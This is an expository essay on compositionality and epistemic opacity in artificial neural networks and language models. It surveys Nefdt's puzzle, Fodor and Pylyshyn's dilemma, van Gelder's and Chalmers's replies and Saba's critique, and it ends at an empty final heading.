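# Opacity and compositional structure in artificial neural networks

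## What compositional structure is, and what makes a network opaque

A language has compositionality if the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way those parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Linguists and philosophers commonly ascribe this property to human languages, and logicians build it into artificial ones. An artificial neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and they handle sentences nobody has written before. Researchers disagree about whether the models do this by composing meanings. They also disagree about whether anyone could find out, because large networks are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow or state the relevant steps inside them even with access to every number.

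### Constituents and other pieces of a sentence

*Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024) uses the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". The sentence divides into a noun phrase, "the kitten", and a verb phrase, "sleeps quietly". One function takes the meanings of "the" and "kitten" and returns a meaning for the phrase, α. Another does the same for "sleeps" and "quietly" and returns β. A third takes α and β and returns the meaning of the sentence. Nothing else enters the calculation, so the meaning of the sentence can change only if the words or their arrangement change.

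In logic, compositional structure can be exact. The German logician Gottlob Frege designed a formal language in which a name stands for an object and a predicate such as "conquered" stands for a function from two objects to a truth value. The function returns "true" for Caesar and Gaul and "false" for Cicero and Gaul.

The parts of an English sentence are harder to identify. Grammarians call a group of words that behaves as a unit a constituent, and one test for a constituent is whether a speaker can move the words to the front of the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) applies this test to the words "the book fell". They pass in "the boy believed the book fell", since "the book fell, the boy believed" is acceptable English. They fail in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", where moving them to the front produces nonsense. Whether "the book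 fell" is a constituent therefore depends on the structure of the sentence around it.

Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, counts a piece of a sentence as a meaningful part only if it plays a significant role in determining the meaning of the whole. Nefdt starts from the formal theory of parts and wholes, which requires only that nothing is a part of itself, that two things are never parts of each other, and that a part of a part is a part of the whole. Under these conditions, "man walked" is a part of "a man walked into the room", even though it is not a constituent. Nefdt's definition also excludes some constituents, such as the "it" in "it is raining", which fills the subject position that English grammar requires but on most accounts adds nothing to the meaning. A meaningful part can be smaller than a word, like "de-" in "decomposition".

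This restriction matters because the bare principle is very easy to satisfy. Suppose a function m assigns meanings to strings of words in any way at all, however erratic. In 1994 Wlodek Zadrozny showed how to construct a second assignment, μ, that obeys two equations:

μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

Here s.t is the string s followed by the string t. The first equation makes μ compositional, since the new meaning of the longer string comes from the new meanings of its two pieces. The second ensures that no information is lost, because applying the new meaning of a string to the string itself gives back the old meaning. Theo Janssen had earlier proved a counterpart, in which the theorist keeps the meanings and changes the grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compositionality constrains a theory only when combined with independent assumptions about grammar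 and meaning. Likewise, an investigator who is free to divide a network's internal states and assign meanings to the pieces in any way risks finding composition whatever the network does.

### Why new sentences suggest composition

The usual case for composition in human speakers rests on two abilities. The first, productivity, is the ability to understand an enormous range of new sentences. A speaker who has never come across the word "lugubrious" needs someone to explain it, but a new sentence made of familiar words normally needs no explanation. The speaker knows what the sentence's constituents mean and the rules for combining them, and can work out the sentence from that knowledge. Compositionality explains why that knowledge is enough. If the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole, a speaker who knows them needs nothing else to understand the sentence.

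Systematicity is the way that understanding some sentences brings with it the understanding of others. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* with someone who learns English by memorising a huge phrase book. This person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. In contrast, a native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This is to be expected if the two sentences consist of the same constituents under the same rule, but would be unexplained if each sentence were a single indivisible sign. The argument has a practical advantage over the one from productivity because it does not depend on the idealisation that a finite speaker could in principle understand infinitely many sentences.

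Both arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat them. Chess notation shows how that might happen. The entry "Nb5" records that a knight moves to the square b5, but not which knight or from where. A reader who has followed the game from the start can work that out, and can do the same for any number of new games. If the entry means one particular move, as is natural to assume, then its symbols and their order do not determine its meaning. The reader's understanding is still productive and systematic, because background knowledge supplies what the notation omits. English itself may not be fully systematic either, since it is far from clear that everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" thereby understands "within a watch".

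The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists language models among the challenges to these arguments. The models process and produce new sentences fluently. If they do so without anything like compositional semantics, then fluency with new sentences is poor evidence of composition in machines, and perhaps in people too. The arguments are unaffected if the models do compose. Fluency is compatible with both possibilities, so finding out which is true requires examining what happens between input and output.

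### From weights to word vectors

A neural network consists of many simple units, also known as neurons. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that shifts the sum, and f is the activation function. In the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, f is a threshold function, so the unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. If such a unit has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or". In a unit this small, it is easy to see why the inputs produced the output.

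Deep networks stack such units in layers. The first layer receives the input and the last produces the output. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and each takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. The activations of one layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers.

Training adjusts the network's weights, which start out as random values. The network processes some examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm called back-propagation then works from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions over millions or billions of examples, the network performs the task well. No one decides what a given hidden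 unit should stand for. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network only runs forward, from input to output.

Most language models use the transformer architecture, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains in plain terms. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a vector, called an embedding, that doesn't yet depend on context, so "class" gets the same one in a sentence about schools as in a sentence about economics. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them, mainly through attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted combination of information from the other tokens (only from earlier ones in models that generate text), with weights that reflect relevance in context. In "the student chose the class because it was easy",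 the vector for "it" can therefore take in information from "class". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and different heads can specialise in different relations, such as subject-verb agreement. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then adds one of the likely tokens to the text and repeats the process.

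A transformer has a vector for each token but no separate place for a phrase. If a model forms anything that corresponds to the meaning of "the kitten", it must be in the vector for "kitten", in a later vector, or spread across several, mixed with information about the rest of the text. Because a transformer's connections are the same for every sentence, they don't show a sentence's constituents the way the branches of a grammarian's tree diagram do.

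### Opaque, with every number in view

A neural network can be opaque even though its computations aren't hidden. Søgaard points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that every computation in a network is explicit and that someone could in theory print them all out, but there are far more of them than a person can grasp. Creel makes a related observation about networks that classify images in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. With the weights and the input, an observer could trace thousands of neurons' responses through the layers and predict the final classification, but still not know why the network classifies images successfully or how much each neuron contributed.

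In an analogy that applies here, the physicist Steven Weinberg describes a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature in it, because the record would be complete but in the wrong terms. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, cites the analogy in a discussion of scientific simulations and gives the definition of opacity that much of the later debate starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

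On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and somebody who studies it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that some writers on artificial intelligence use the word for a property of the system, and others for the epistemic situation of the people who deal with it. If opacity is relational, a process can stop being opaque when people learn more, unless the opacity is essential. Whether people can learn enough depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys says this varies with the kind of process, and remarks that even in a mathematical proof one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements of a network are its billions of individual multiplications, no human being will ever know them all. But if they are a smaller number of larger parts, the network might stop being opaque once somebody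 identifies them.

Creel objects to one strand of Humphreys's account, the emphasis on computations too fast for people to follow. Speed is beside the point, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, and anyone can check it afterwards. Checking a large program step by step might take longer than a lifetime, and even a completed check could leave the investigator ignorant of how the steps work together. In place of a single notion, Creel distinguishes three levels at which a system can be transparent or opaque:

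- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it when they relied on two standard software packages whose coding errors came to light only after a team compared their results.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays, for instance, can flip bits in a telescope's electronics and corrupt its data, and no study of the code would reveal it.

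A system can have one of these kinds of transparency without having another. For example, the engineers of a neural network know the learning algorithm, because people wrote it, and they can read the code and log every activation in a run. But they don't know the algorithm that the network has learned, so Creel classes the problem as one of functional transparency.

Søgaard further divides this functional opacity into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data led to its parameters. A doctor who diagnoses cancer can likewise give two kinds of reason: that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, or that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had the disease. A network can be inference-opaque without being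 training-opaque. For example, random starting weights could, by an extremely unlikely chance, exactly match those of a trained network. That network would have no training to explain, but its outputs would be just as hard to account for.

Inference-opacity is the kind of opacity that bears on compositionality, because a network that composes meanings must do so while it turns a sentence into an output. Nefdt holds that this opacity prevents anyone from telling which parts a deep network treats as meaningful. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that the kinds of networks they knew had such parts at all, unless those networks merely implemented a symbolic system. The two positions call for different evidence, because failing to find meaningful parts would not show that none exist.

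## The argument that opacity hides the meaningful parts

By 2020, researchers were testing whether neural networks were compositional, often without saying whether they meant the networks' outputs, their internal states or the steps in between. Nefdt separates the three and argues that the tests show only whether the outputs are compositional. On this argument, nobody can tell whether a deep network's states or steps are compositional, because nobody can identify the meaningful parts it uses.

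### Process, state and outcome

A system has process compositionality if it reaches the whole by actually operating on meaningful parts. Suppose a learner of English, solving equations in class, says "I went back to the drawing board to solve for y" to mean that they walked back to the board. The learner built the sentence from the literal meanings of its words, so the process is compositional. But English speakers will take it to mean that the learner started again, because "back to the drawing board" is an idiom whose conventional meaning can't be split into parts that match its words.

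State compositionality requires only that the result divides into meaningful parts, however it came about. Nefdt compares it to a finished jigsaw, which someone can take apart into meaningful sections whatever order the puzzler worked in. In an example adapted from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó, a child called Arthur understands "this is an apple" and knows that "rain is falling" suits the same occasions as "it is raining", but he doesn't understand "this apple is falling". He has apparently learned what "rain is falling" means by association, without composing it from the meanings of its words. "Rain is falling" still has meaningful parts, and Arthur may recognise that it does.

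Outcome compositionality means that a system's outputs are what composition would give, whatever happens inside the system. Nefdt imagines a program that removes idioms and turns "John kicked the bucket yesterday" into "John died yesterday". The new sentence gets its meaning from its words and their arrangement, but the program may only have swapped one string for another.

The parts in these examples are parts of a sentence. When Nefdt turns to networks, the state is that of the network itself, which someone could inspect by stopping the computation midway. This change matters because Nefdt also describes outcome compositionality as a local case of state compositionality. A network that wrote "John died yesterday" would already have shown some state compositionality if the state were simply the output text. But if the state is a set of activations, the output doesn't establish state compositionality,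 because the network might produce the sentence from activations in which nothing corresponds to John.

Nefdt sets a high standard for process compositionality by requiring that the process work on the actual materials of the parts. The philosopher Jeffry Pelletier describes a brain in which one group of neurons is active during one task, another group during a second task, and perhaps an entirely new group when the person does both together. If the activity in the combined task still depended in a regular way on the activity in the separate tasks, Nefdt would count that as state compositionality, but not as process compositionality, because the original materials are gone. A transformer raises the same difficulty, since every layer revises the vectors it receives. The vector that carries the meaning of a phrase might depend on the word meanings in a regular way without containing them.

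### A hundred sentences, known in two ways

To show how process and state compositionality differ, Nefdt uses an example that the philosopher Gareth Evans published in 1981. Evans imagined a language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". "Fa" therefore means that John is bald, and "Gb" that Harry is happy.

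A speaker could know this language as a list of 100 sentences, each stored with its meaning. Another speaker could know the meanings of the 20 words and the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name stands for. The list and the rule assign the same meaning to every sentence, so the two speakers would give the same answers to any question about what the sentences mean. In Nefdt's terms, the speaker with the rule has process compositionality. The speaker with the list has only state compositionality, because the sentences have parts but the speaker uses each one whole.

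Evans proposed to tell such speakers apart by how they gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. If the speaker with the rule forgets the name a, that speaker loses the ten sentences containing it, "Fa" to "Oa", and keeps the other 90. The speaker with the list could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga", or the reverse, because nothing in the list connects them. The two kinds of speaker also learn differently. The ten sentences "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on to "Oj" include every word once. A pupil who learns the words and the rule from a teacher's explanation of those ten can understand the other 90 without further help, whereas a pupil who stores whole sentences must learn each of the 90 separately.

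Martin Davies later extended the method to a finer distinction. A speaker might have no general rule for combining names with predicates, and instead have separate instructions for each predicate. If this speaker forgot a word, they would lose ten sentences, just as a speaker with a general rule would. Davies therefore suggested looking at how speakers revise what they know. Someone who started applying a general rule differently would reinterpret all 100 sentences, but someone with ten sets of instructions could revise one and leave the other nine alone.

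Speakers need not be able to state any of this. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, reads Evans's axioms as descriptions of speakers' dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, not as things that speakers themselves believe. This reading makes the example easier to apply to machines. Saying that a network treats "kitten" as a meaningful part can mean that some component or state makes the same systematic difference to every sentence containing the word, even if the network has no beliefs about the word.

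Evans's example supports Nefdt's claim that correct outputs don't reveal the process that produced them. It also shows that there can be other evidence of the process, in which abilities a system learns or loses together.

### The premises

Two principles connect compositionality with opacity. According to the Meaningful Parts Principle, the parts of an expression can determine its meaning only if some of them are meaningful. According to the Knowable Parts Principle, someone who knows the meaning of a whole expression must be able to identify its meaningful parts, but need not know what those parts mean. For example, a reader can pick out the parts of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" without knowing what it would be for an idea to sleep.

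With these principles, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system can be compositional, in its process or its state, only if there are meaningful parts.
2. To know that a system has process compositionality, an investigator must be able to identify the parts it operates on. To know that it has state compositionality, the investigator must be able to identify some meaningful parts, though not necessarily those that the system used.
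3. The opacity of deep networks prevents investigators from identifying these parts.
4. Good performance is evidence only of outcome compositionality, which doesn't guarantee the other two kinds.
5. Therefore, nobody can currently say whether a deep network that processes language has process or state compositionality.

The requirement that investigators identify the parts goes beyond the Knowable Parts Principle as Nefdt words it. The principle is about knowing what an expression means, whereas the conclusion is about knowing how a system arrives at that meaning. A linguist can identify every constituent of "the kitten sleeps quietly" without knowing how anybody's brain processes the sentence. The requirement may also be too strong, because investigators can sometimes know that something has parts before they can identify them. Gregor Mendel inferred from the proportions of traits in his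 pea plants that parents pass on discrete hereditary factors, long before anyone could identify a gene. If whole groups of sentences became unintelligible to a network at the same time, that would also be some evidence of shared parts, even if nobody had located them.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that opacity hides the parts. Nefdt grants that engineers know the architecture of a network and choose its mathematical functions in advance. The problem is what the trained network does with its input, and it has two stages. At the first, it is unclear which parts of the input matter. Anyone can read the words of "the kitten sleeps quietly", but they can't tell from the words alone whether the network computes something from "the kitten" as a unit or relies on a pairing like "kitten sleeps", which is not a constituent. The difficulty grows at the second stage, because each later layer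 receives the previous layer's activations instead of the words. Someone who doesn't know what the first layer extracted from the sentence doesn't know what the second layer is processing either.

Nefdt was writing mainly about recurrent networks, which were then the usual choice for language. They read a sentence one word at a time, and their state at each step depends on the new word and on the previous state:

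hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the word at step t and hₜ is the resulting state. By the end of "the kitten sleeps quietly", the contribution of "the" has passed through the function f four times, each time combined with something else. The obscurity therefore increases along the sentence as well as through the layers.

A later layer can still be readable when its input is obscure, however. An investigator might discover that certain activations in the tenth layer always indicate the subject of a sentence without tracing how the first nine layers produced them. Nefdt also offers little direct evidence that the meaningful parts can't be found. The argument relies mostly on other philosophers' descriptions of networks. Schubbach emphasises that networks follow no explicit procedure, Müller that they change as new data arrive, and Sullivan that modellers cannot predict which data will matter most.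 Nefdt takes their shared concern to be uncertainty about which parts a system treats as meaningful. That interpretation is reasonable, but it isn't based on searching a particular network for such parts.

### Back-propagation belongs to training

Nefdt argues that back-propagation, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, plays a large role in hiding the network's meaningful parts. If the algorithm keeps changing the weights of thousands of connections, it is very hard to isolate a stable meaning for anything in the network. Nefdt says that someone could stop the computation and look at its state, but back-propagation would still leave them with no clear path from that state to the final one.

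A network's weights change during training but normally stay fixed in use. An investigator who stops a trained network halfway through a computation can calculate the remaining layers and get exactly the output the network would have produced. Each step is completely determined, although the investigator may not be able to say what the intermediate numbers represent.

Søgaard provides a way to separate the two problems by tracing inference-opacity and training-opacity each to a single property of deep networks. A network whose weights matched a trained network's by chance would be inference-opaque without any history of back-propagation, so back-propagation cannot be what makes a network inference-opaque. It does explain why nobody can look up the meaningful parts in the designers' notes. The programmers of a chess computer such as Deep Blue chose its steps for a purpose, but nobody chose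 what a trained network's hidden units would respond to. Further training can also make earlier findings out of date, though Nefdt accepts in a note that change alone does not prevent transparency. Dynamic semantics, a group of formal theories that treat a sentence's meaning as the way it updates the context, involves constant change and still has clearly identifiable parts.

Nefdt also suggests reading a weight as a measure of the importance a system assigns to a piece of information. Even fixed weights would be a poor guide to importance, because a large weight contributes nothing when its input is zero, and later layers can cancel any contribution it does make.

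The argument can rest on inference-opacity alone, without back-propagation. But inference-opacity concerns only what experts can say on inspection. A chemist cannot tell what a clear liquid contains by looking at it, but can test it. To conclude that nobody can identify the parts, Nefdt must add that the available tests reveal nothing beyond outcomes. Nefdt does claim that indirect methods give "some traction" on outcome compositionality only, but in another note mentions more direct approaches, including work from 2019 that looked for symbolic structure inside recurrent networks. The claim about the available tests was therefore open to dispute even when Nefdt made it.

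### What ignorance of the parts establishes

A network may have meaningful parts even if nobody can identify them. Nefdt says that networks may turn out to use compositional rules, but that their opacity prevents anyone from showing it. Elsewhere the paper makes the stronger claim that networks satisfy neither the Knowable Parts Principle nor the Meaningful Parts Principle. Opacity could explain a failure of the Knowable Parts Principle, which is about what people can identify. But the Meaningful Parts Principle is about whether the parts exist, and a modeller's inability to predict which data will matter doesn't show that they don't. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, which leaves open whether networks have meaningful parts.

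Nefdt is equally cautious about arguments against composition. Lake and Baroni concluded from networks' failures on SCAN, a test made of artificial commands, that the networks were not compositional. Nefdt objects that they inferred a process from an outcome.

If attributing process compositionality depended on reading the meaningful parts of a sentence off a speaker's neurons, linguists couldn't attribute it to people, because no neuroscientist can do that. In later work consistent with this, Nefdt and Christopher Potts leave open which of the three kinds of compositionality describes human processing. They suggest that people may use "better late than never" as a memorised phrase, even though a linguist could analyse it word by word. Anyone who accepts Nefdt's standard for machines must therefore accept that fluency with new sentences is weaker evidence about human processing than it is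 in the traditional arguments.

Nefdt also limits the conclusion to the current state of science. Nefdt at one point calls claims about networks' compositionality "potentially impossible to evaluate", but ends the paper by saying that the puzzle remains "for the present state of the science". A permanent barrier would fit badly with Nefdt's criticism of Humphreys's definition of essential opacity. Nefdt objects that relativity might have seemed opaque to Newton's followers, and that the definition assumes a clear grasp of the limits of human knowledge. The same objection applies to any claim that the parts of a network will always stay hidden.

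Nefdt exempts networks that classify images. Visual perception, Nefdt holds, isn't necessarily compositional even in people, so the question of meaningful parts doesn't obviously arise there. Image networks may be just as opaque, but their opacity wouldn't create this particular problem. In a note, Nefdt records Szabó's doubt about the exemption. People systematically interpret visual scenes they have never encountered before, and the best explanation might be that they rely on the smallest interpretable parts of a scene and the way those parts are combined. This is the usual argument for composition in language, applied to vision. If it succeeds, the puzzle extends to image networks. Anyone who rejects it for vision needs to explain why the same reasoning is any better for sentences. Nefdt and Potts now list vision among the areas of cognition for which researchers have proposed versions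 of the principle of compositionality.

### Removing components and comparing networks

As a partial remedy, Nefdt suggests combining the study of individual networks with comparisons between them. One way to study an individual network is ablation, a technique borrowed from neuroscience, in which the experimenter removes a component and compares the network's behaviour before and after. This is Evans's test of what disappears together, except that the experimenter causes the damage. Nefdt notes that image networks sometimes recovered from ablation after a little further training, which can hide what the missing component did. Nefdt thinks this is less of a problem when studying people who lose language through brain damage.

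The comparisons are meant to find what stays the same from one network to another. Nefdt takes the idea from Kent Johnson's work on grammars, which borrows the notion of an invariant from physics. An invariant is a property that survives a transformation. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the numbers depend on the scale, but a day whose temperature is midway between those of two other days is midway on both scales. Johnson proposes that when two grammars make the same predictions in different vocabularies, their real content about the language is what they share. Nefdt would train different networks on the same texts, look for processes they have in common, and ask which differences in architecture led to different outputs for the same input.

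Johnson's idea is difficult to apply to networks. Evans's list and rule make the same predictions about what all 100 sentences mean. If making the same predictions were enough to make two systems equivalent, "storing sentences" and "composing them" would be two ways of describing the same thing, and Nefdt wants to detect the difference between them. Researchers must therefore look for invariants in the networks' internal workings, or in what happens when the networks learn or are damaged. Finding none would not rule out composition, because two networks could each compose meanings from its own set of parts. Conversely, a shared feature might reflect the common training texts and play no role in the processing.

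### Later versions of the view

Three years later, Nefdt (2023) proposed in *Are machines radically contextualist?* that the best interpretation of meaning in machines is radically contextualist. Contextualists in the philosophy of language hold that a word's contribution to a sentence depends on the context, and radical contextualists think this dependence is pervasive. If machines are like that, an investigator should not expect to find one meaning that "kitten" carries from sentence to sentence. The word could still be a meaningful part, since it could play a significant role in each sentence, but the role would vary.

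In *Epistemic Opacity*, a master's thesis that Nefdt supervised, Schoeman (2024) argues for a more lasting kind of opacity, which is an emergent feature of neural networks, as it is of brains. An emergent feature, in this sense, is one that a whole system has but its parts lack, and that adding up the parts fails to explain. Schoeman attributes the opacity to three operations. A network breaks each piece of information into fragments and distributes them over many units. It mixes them with fragments of other pieces. Each unit then reduces what it receives to a single output, which cannot preserve all the detail. Schoeman concludes that by the time something recognisable appears, the reasoning behind it has been lost.

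Information missing from one unit's output may still be recoverable from the layer as a whole, however. Suppose two units receive the numbers x and y, and one computes u = x + y while the other computes v = x − y. Neither output alone determines x or y, since a sum of 10 could come from 3 and 7 or from 4 and 6. The two outputs together determine both, because x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. Real networks are far more complicated and may discard information permanently, but fragmentation and mixing alone don't make the parts unrecoverable. Schoeman also allows that it may in time become possible to calculate the whole from the parts.

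Nefdt's position has become more favourable to composition. In a 2024 encyclopedia entry, Nefdt and Potts wrote that large language models seem, "at least in some instances, to arrive at process compositional analyses", and that this may explain their success with new expressions. The 2020 paper had held that nobody could tell whether they did. The entry is brief and cites no experiments to justify the change, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. In a talk at the Australian National University, Raphaël Millière went further and argued that networks need not be uninterpretable black boxes. Millière hypothesised that attention lets transformers compose vectors in a way that explains much of their success.

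In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt describe the inner workings of language models as largely a black box, despite progress in interpreting them. But they also say that researchers can find out which parts of a model represent particular structures by intervening on its activations, and they cite ablation evidence that models often divide a task among separable subnetworks. These claims are compatible, because researchers can establish what one component does while most of the network remains unexplained. They are harder to reconcile with the premise that opacity prevents researchers from identifying any meaningful parts.

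## The stronger claim that there are no meaningful parts to find

Nefdt's conclusion concerns what investigators can know about a deep network. A stronger claim is that the network has no meaningful parts. That claim conflicts with Nefdt's position, because anyone who could prove it would know that the network isn't compositional.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known argument for the stronger claim is a dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed in 1988 for theories that treat the mind as a neural network. Either the network lacks constituent structure and cannot explain systematicity, or it has constituent structure and merely implements a symbolic system.

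Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The second writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P, however complex P and Q are. The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains the expression "A". The network's "A&B" node has no part that means A. Only its label contains an "A", and the label is a note for human readers, so the network would behave the same if somebody swapped the labels.

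Most networks spread each representation over many units, so their representations have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a part counts as a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. A pattern over a thousand units could mean "A and B" without any portion of it meaning A.

They also consider networks that represent a sentence as a set of features, such as John-subject, loves and Mary-object. This fails for longer sentences, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". A designer could add more specific features, such as being the person who loves Mary, but would then need roughly as many basic features as there are sentences.

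Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can avoid these problems by implementing a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols. They object only that such a network would add nothing new to psychology, because psychologists could explain thought by the symbols alone. But a language model that implements a symbolic system has meaningful parts and composes meanings from them. The dilemma therefore doesn't show that any particular model lacks such parts. Its defenders would also need to show that the model doesn't implement a symbolic system, and they can't show this just by pointing out that it is a neural network.

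### Parts that the whole does not contain

The dilemma also assumes that a network can compose only the way a symbolic system does. Tim van Gelder (1989) rejected this assumption in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* by distinguishing two kinds of composition. In concatenative composition, an expression physically contains its constituents, as the formula "~P" ("not P") contains "P". Functional composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its constituents and for recovering them from it, so the expression need not physically contain them.

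Van Gelder illustrates functional composition with a code, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, that turns formulas into numbers. Suppose "~" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5. The number for "~P" uses them as powers of the first two primes:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The number 1944 can encode the pair 3 and 5, because it is divisible by 2 exactly three times and by 3 exactly five times. Anyone who knows the code can recover both numbers, although neither appears among the digits of "1944". An investigator who only split the numeral into digits would wrongly conclude that it had no meaningful parts.

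The calculation that produces 1944 starts from 3 and 5, so it operates on meaningful parts even though the result contains neither. The result has state compositionality if factorising counts as a way of dividing a state, but not if the investigator may only cut the state into pieces. Allowing any procedure would make composition trivial, as in Zadrozny's construction. Van Gelder's requirement that the procedures be general is essential because it rules out inventing a new decoding for each expression.

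Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a system can respond to the structure of a representation only if the constituents are explicitly present. On this view, parts that are merely recoverable would have no effect on what the system does. For example, a machine that stores the numbers 3 and 5 as 1944 (2³ × 3⁵) but never factorises it makes no use of the 3 and the 5.

### From active to passive without unpacking

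David Chalmers answered this objection with an experiment in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network, of a type designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, learned to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to restore the sentence from the pattern. Chalmers then used 75 of the pairs to train a second network to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. On the remaining 50 active sentences, the output decoded to the correct passive every time. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

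The second network never unpacked a sentence into words, and Chalmers concludes that networks can respond to structure without first extracting the constituents. If the network had memorised the 75 pairs as unrelated associations, it should have done no better than chance on the other 50.

The experiment was small, and the compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the second network was tested on anything new. Chalmers also had a decoder from the start, because the compressing network learned to decode as well as encode, whereas researchers studying a language model don't start with one. Still, a single working example is enough to refute the claim that recoverable parts must play no role in a network's processing.

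*Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (Chalmers, 1990) had already identified a structural flaw in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network with one node per concept cannot compose, and that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference. Together, these claims would rule out composition in every network, including one that implements a Turing machine, which everyone agrees can compose. Chalmers compares exempting such networks to proving that life could not have arisen on any planet and then, when somebody mentions Earth, replying that the proof covers only the other planets.

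Chalmers argues that the mistake is to extend a conclusion about single nodes to distributed patterns. If each concept has a fixed node, activating the nodes for "John", "loves" and "the girl" produces the same state whoever loves whom. A distributed pattern for "John" can vary with John's role in the sentence, so the two sentences can have different states. This variation makes composition possible but also makes the parts harder to find, because no single pattern always stands for John.

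Some read Fodor and Pylyshyn differently, as arguing that only systems whose symbols contain their constituents can compose. This version does make an exception for networks that implement symbolic systems. Chalmers objects that it assumes the point in dispute, and van Gelder's number code is a counterexample to it.

Fodor and McLaughlin also demanded an explanation of why human thought has to be systematic, since showing that someone can build a systematic network doesn't explain this. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the proposed networks, including Chalmers's, met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. But that challenge was to explain human cognition, and a particular language model can have meaningful parts even if other networks lack them.

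### Saba's case for conceding defeat

Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, revived the stronger claim in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Browne and Swift had argued in 2020 that researchers must either find a way to extract the meanings in a network's hidden layers or "concede defeat". Saba recommends conceding, for the following reasons:

1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
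2. There can be no semantics unless composition is invertible, so that someone can get from the whole back to its parts.
3. Composition in deep networks is irreversible.
4. Therefore, nobody can explain what deep networks do.

Saba imagines someone explaining why a network labelled a picture "building". The explanation is that neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that the label would have been "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Saba objects that infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give 0.87, so nobody can tell from that number what the neuron combined.

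In a trained network, however, an investigator can look up both the weights and the inputs, so there is no need to work backwards from the sum. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs are 1.2 and 0.9, the neuron added 0.6 and 0.27 to get 0.87.

The second premise is also too strong. Frege's function for "conquered" returns "true" for every pair in which the first conquered the second, so nobody can recover Caesar from the word "true", yet Frege's language is compositional. Saba points out that symbolic systems also keep the syntactic structure, which records how the parts fit together. A log of a network's activations is just as complete a record of the computation, though it doesn't mark which entries are meaningful.

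Irreversible steps can still destroy information. If a later layer has lost the distinction between two words, no procedure can recover it from that layer alone. This would count against state compositionality in that layer, but the network might have composed the words in an earlier layer.

Saba also accepts that groups of hidden units usually represent some recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that no collection of neurons yields any meaning.

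### Hidden nodes without inherent meaning

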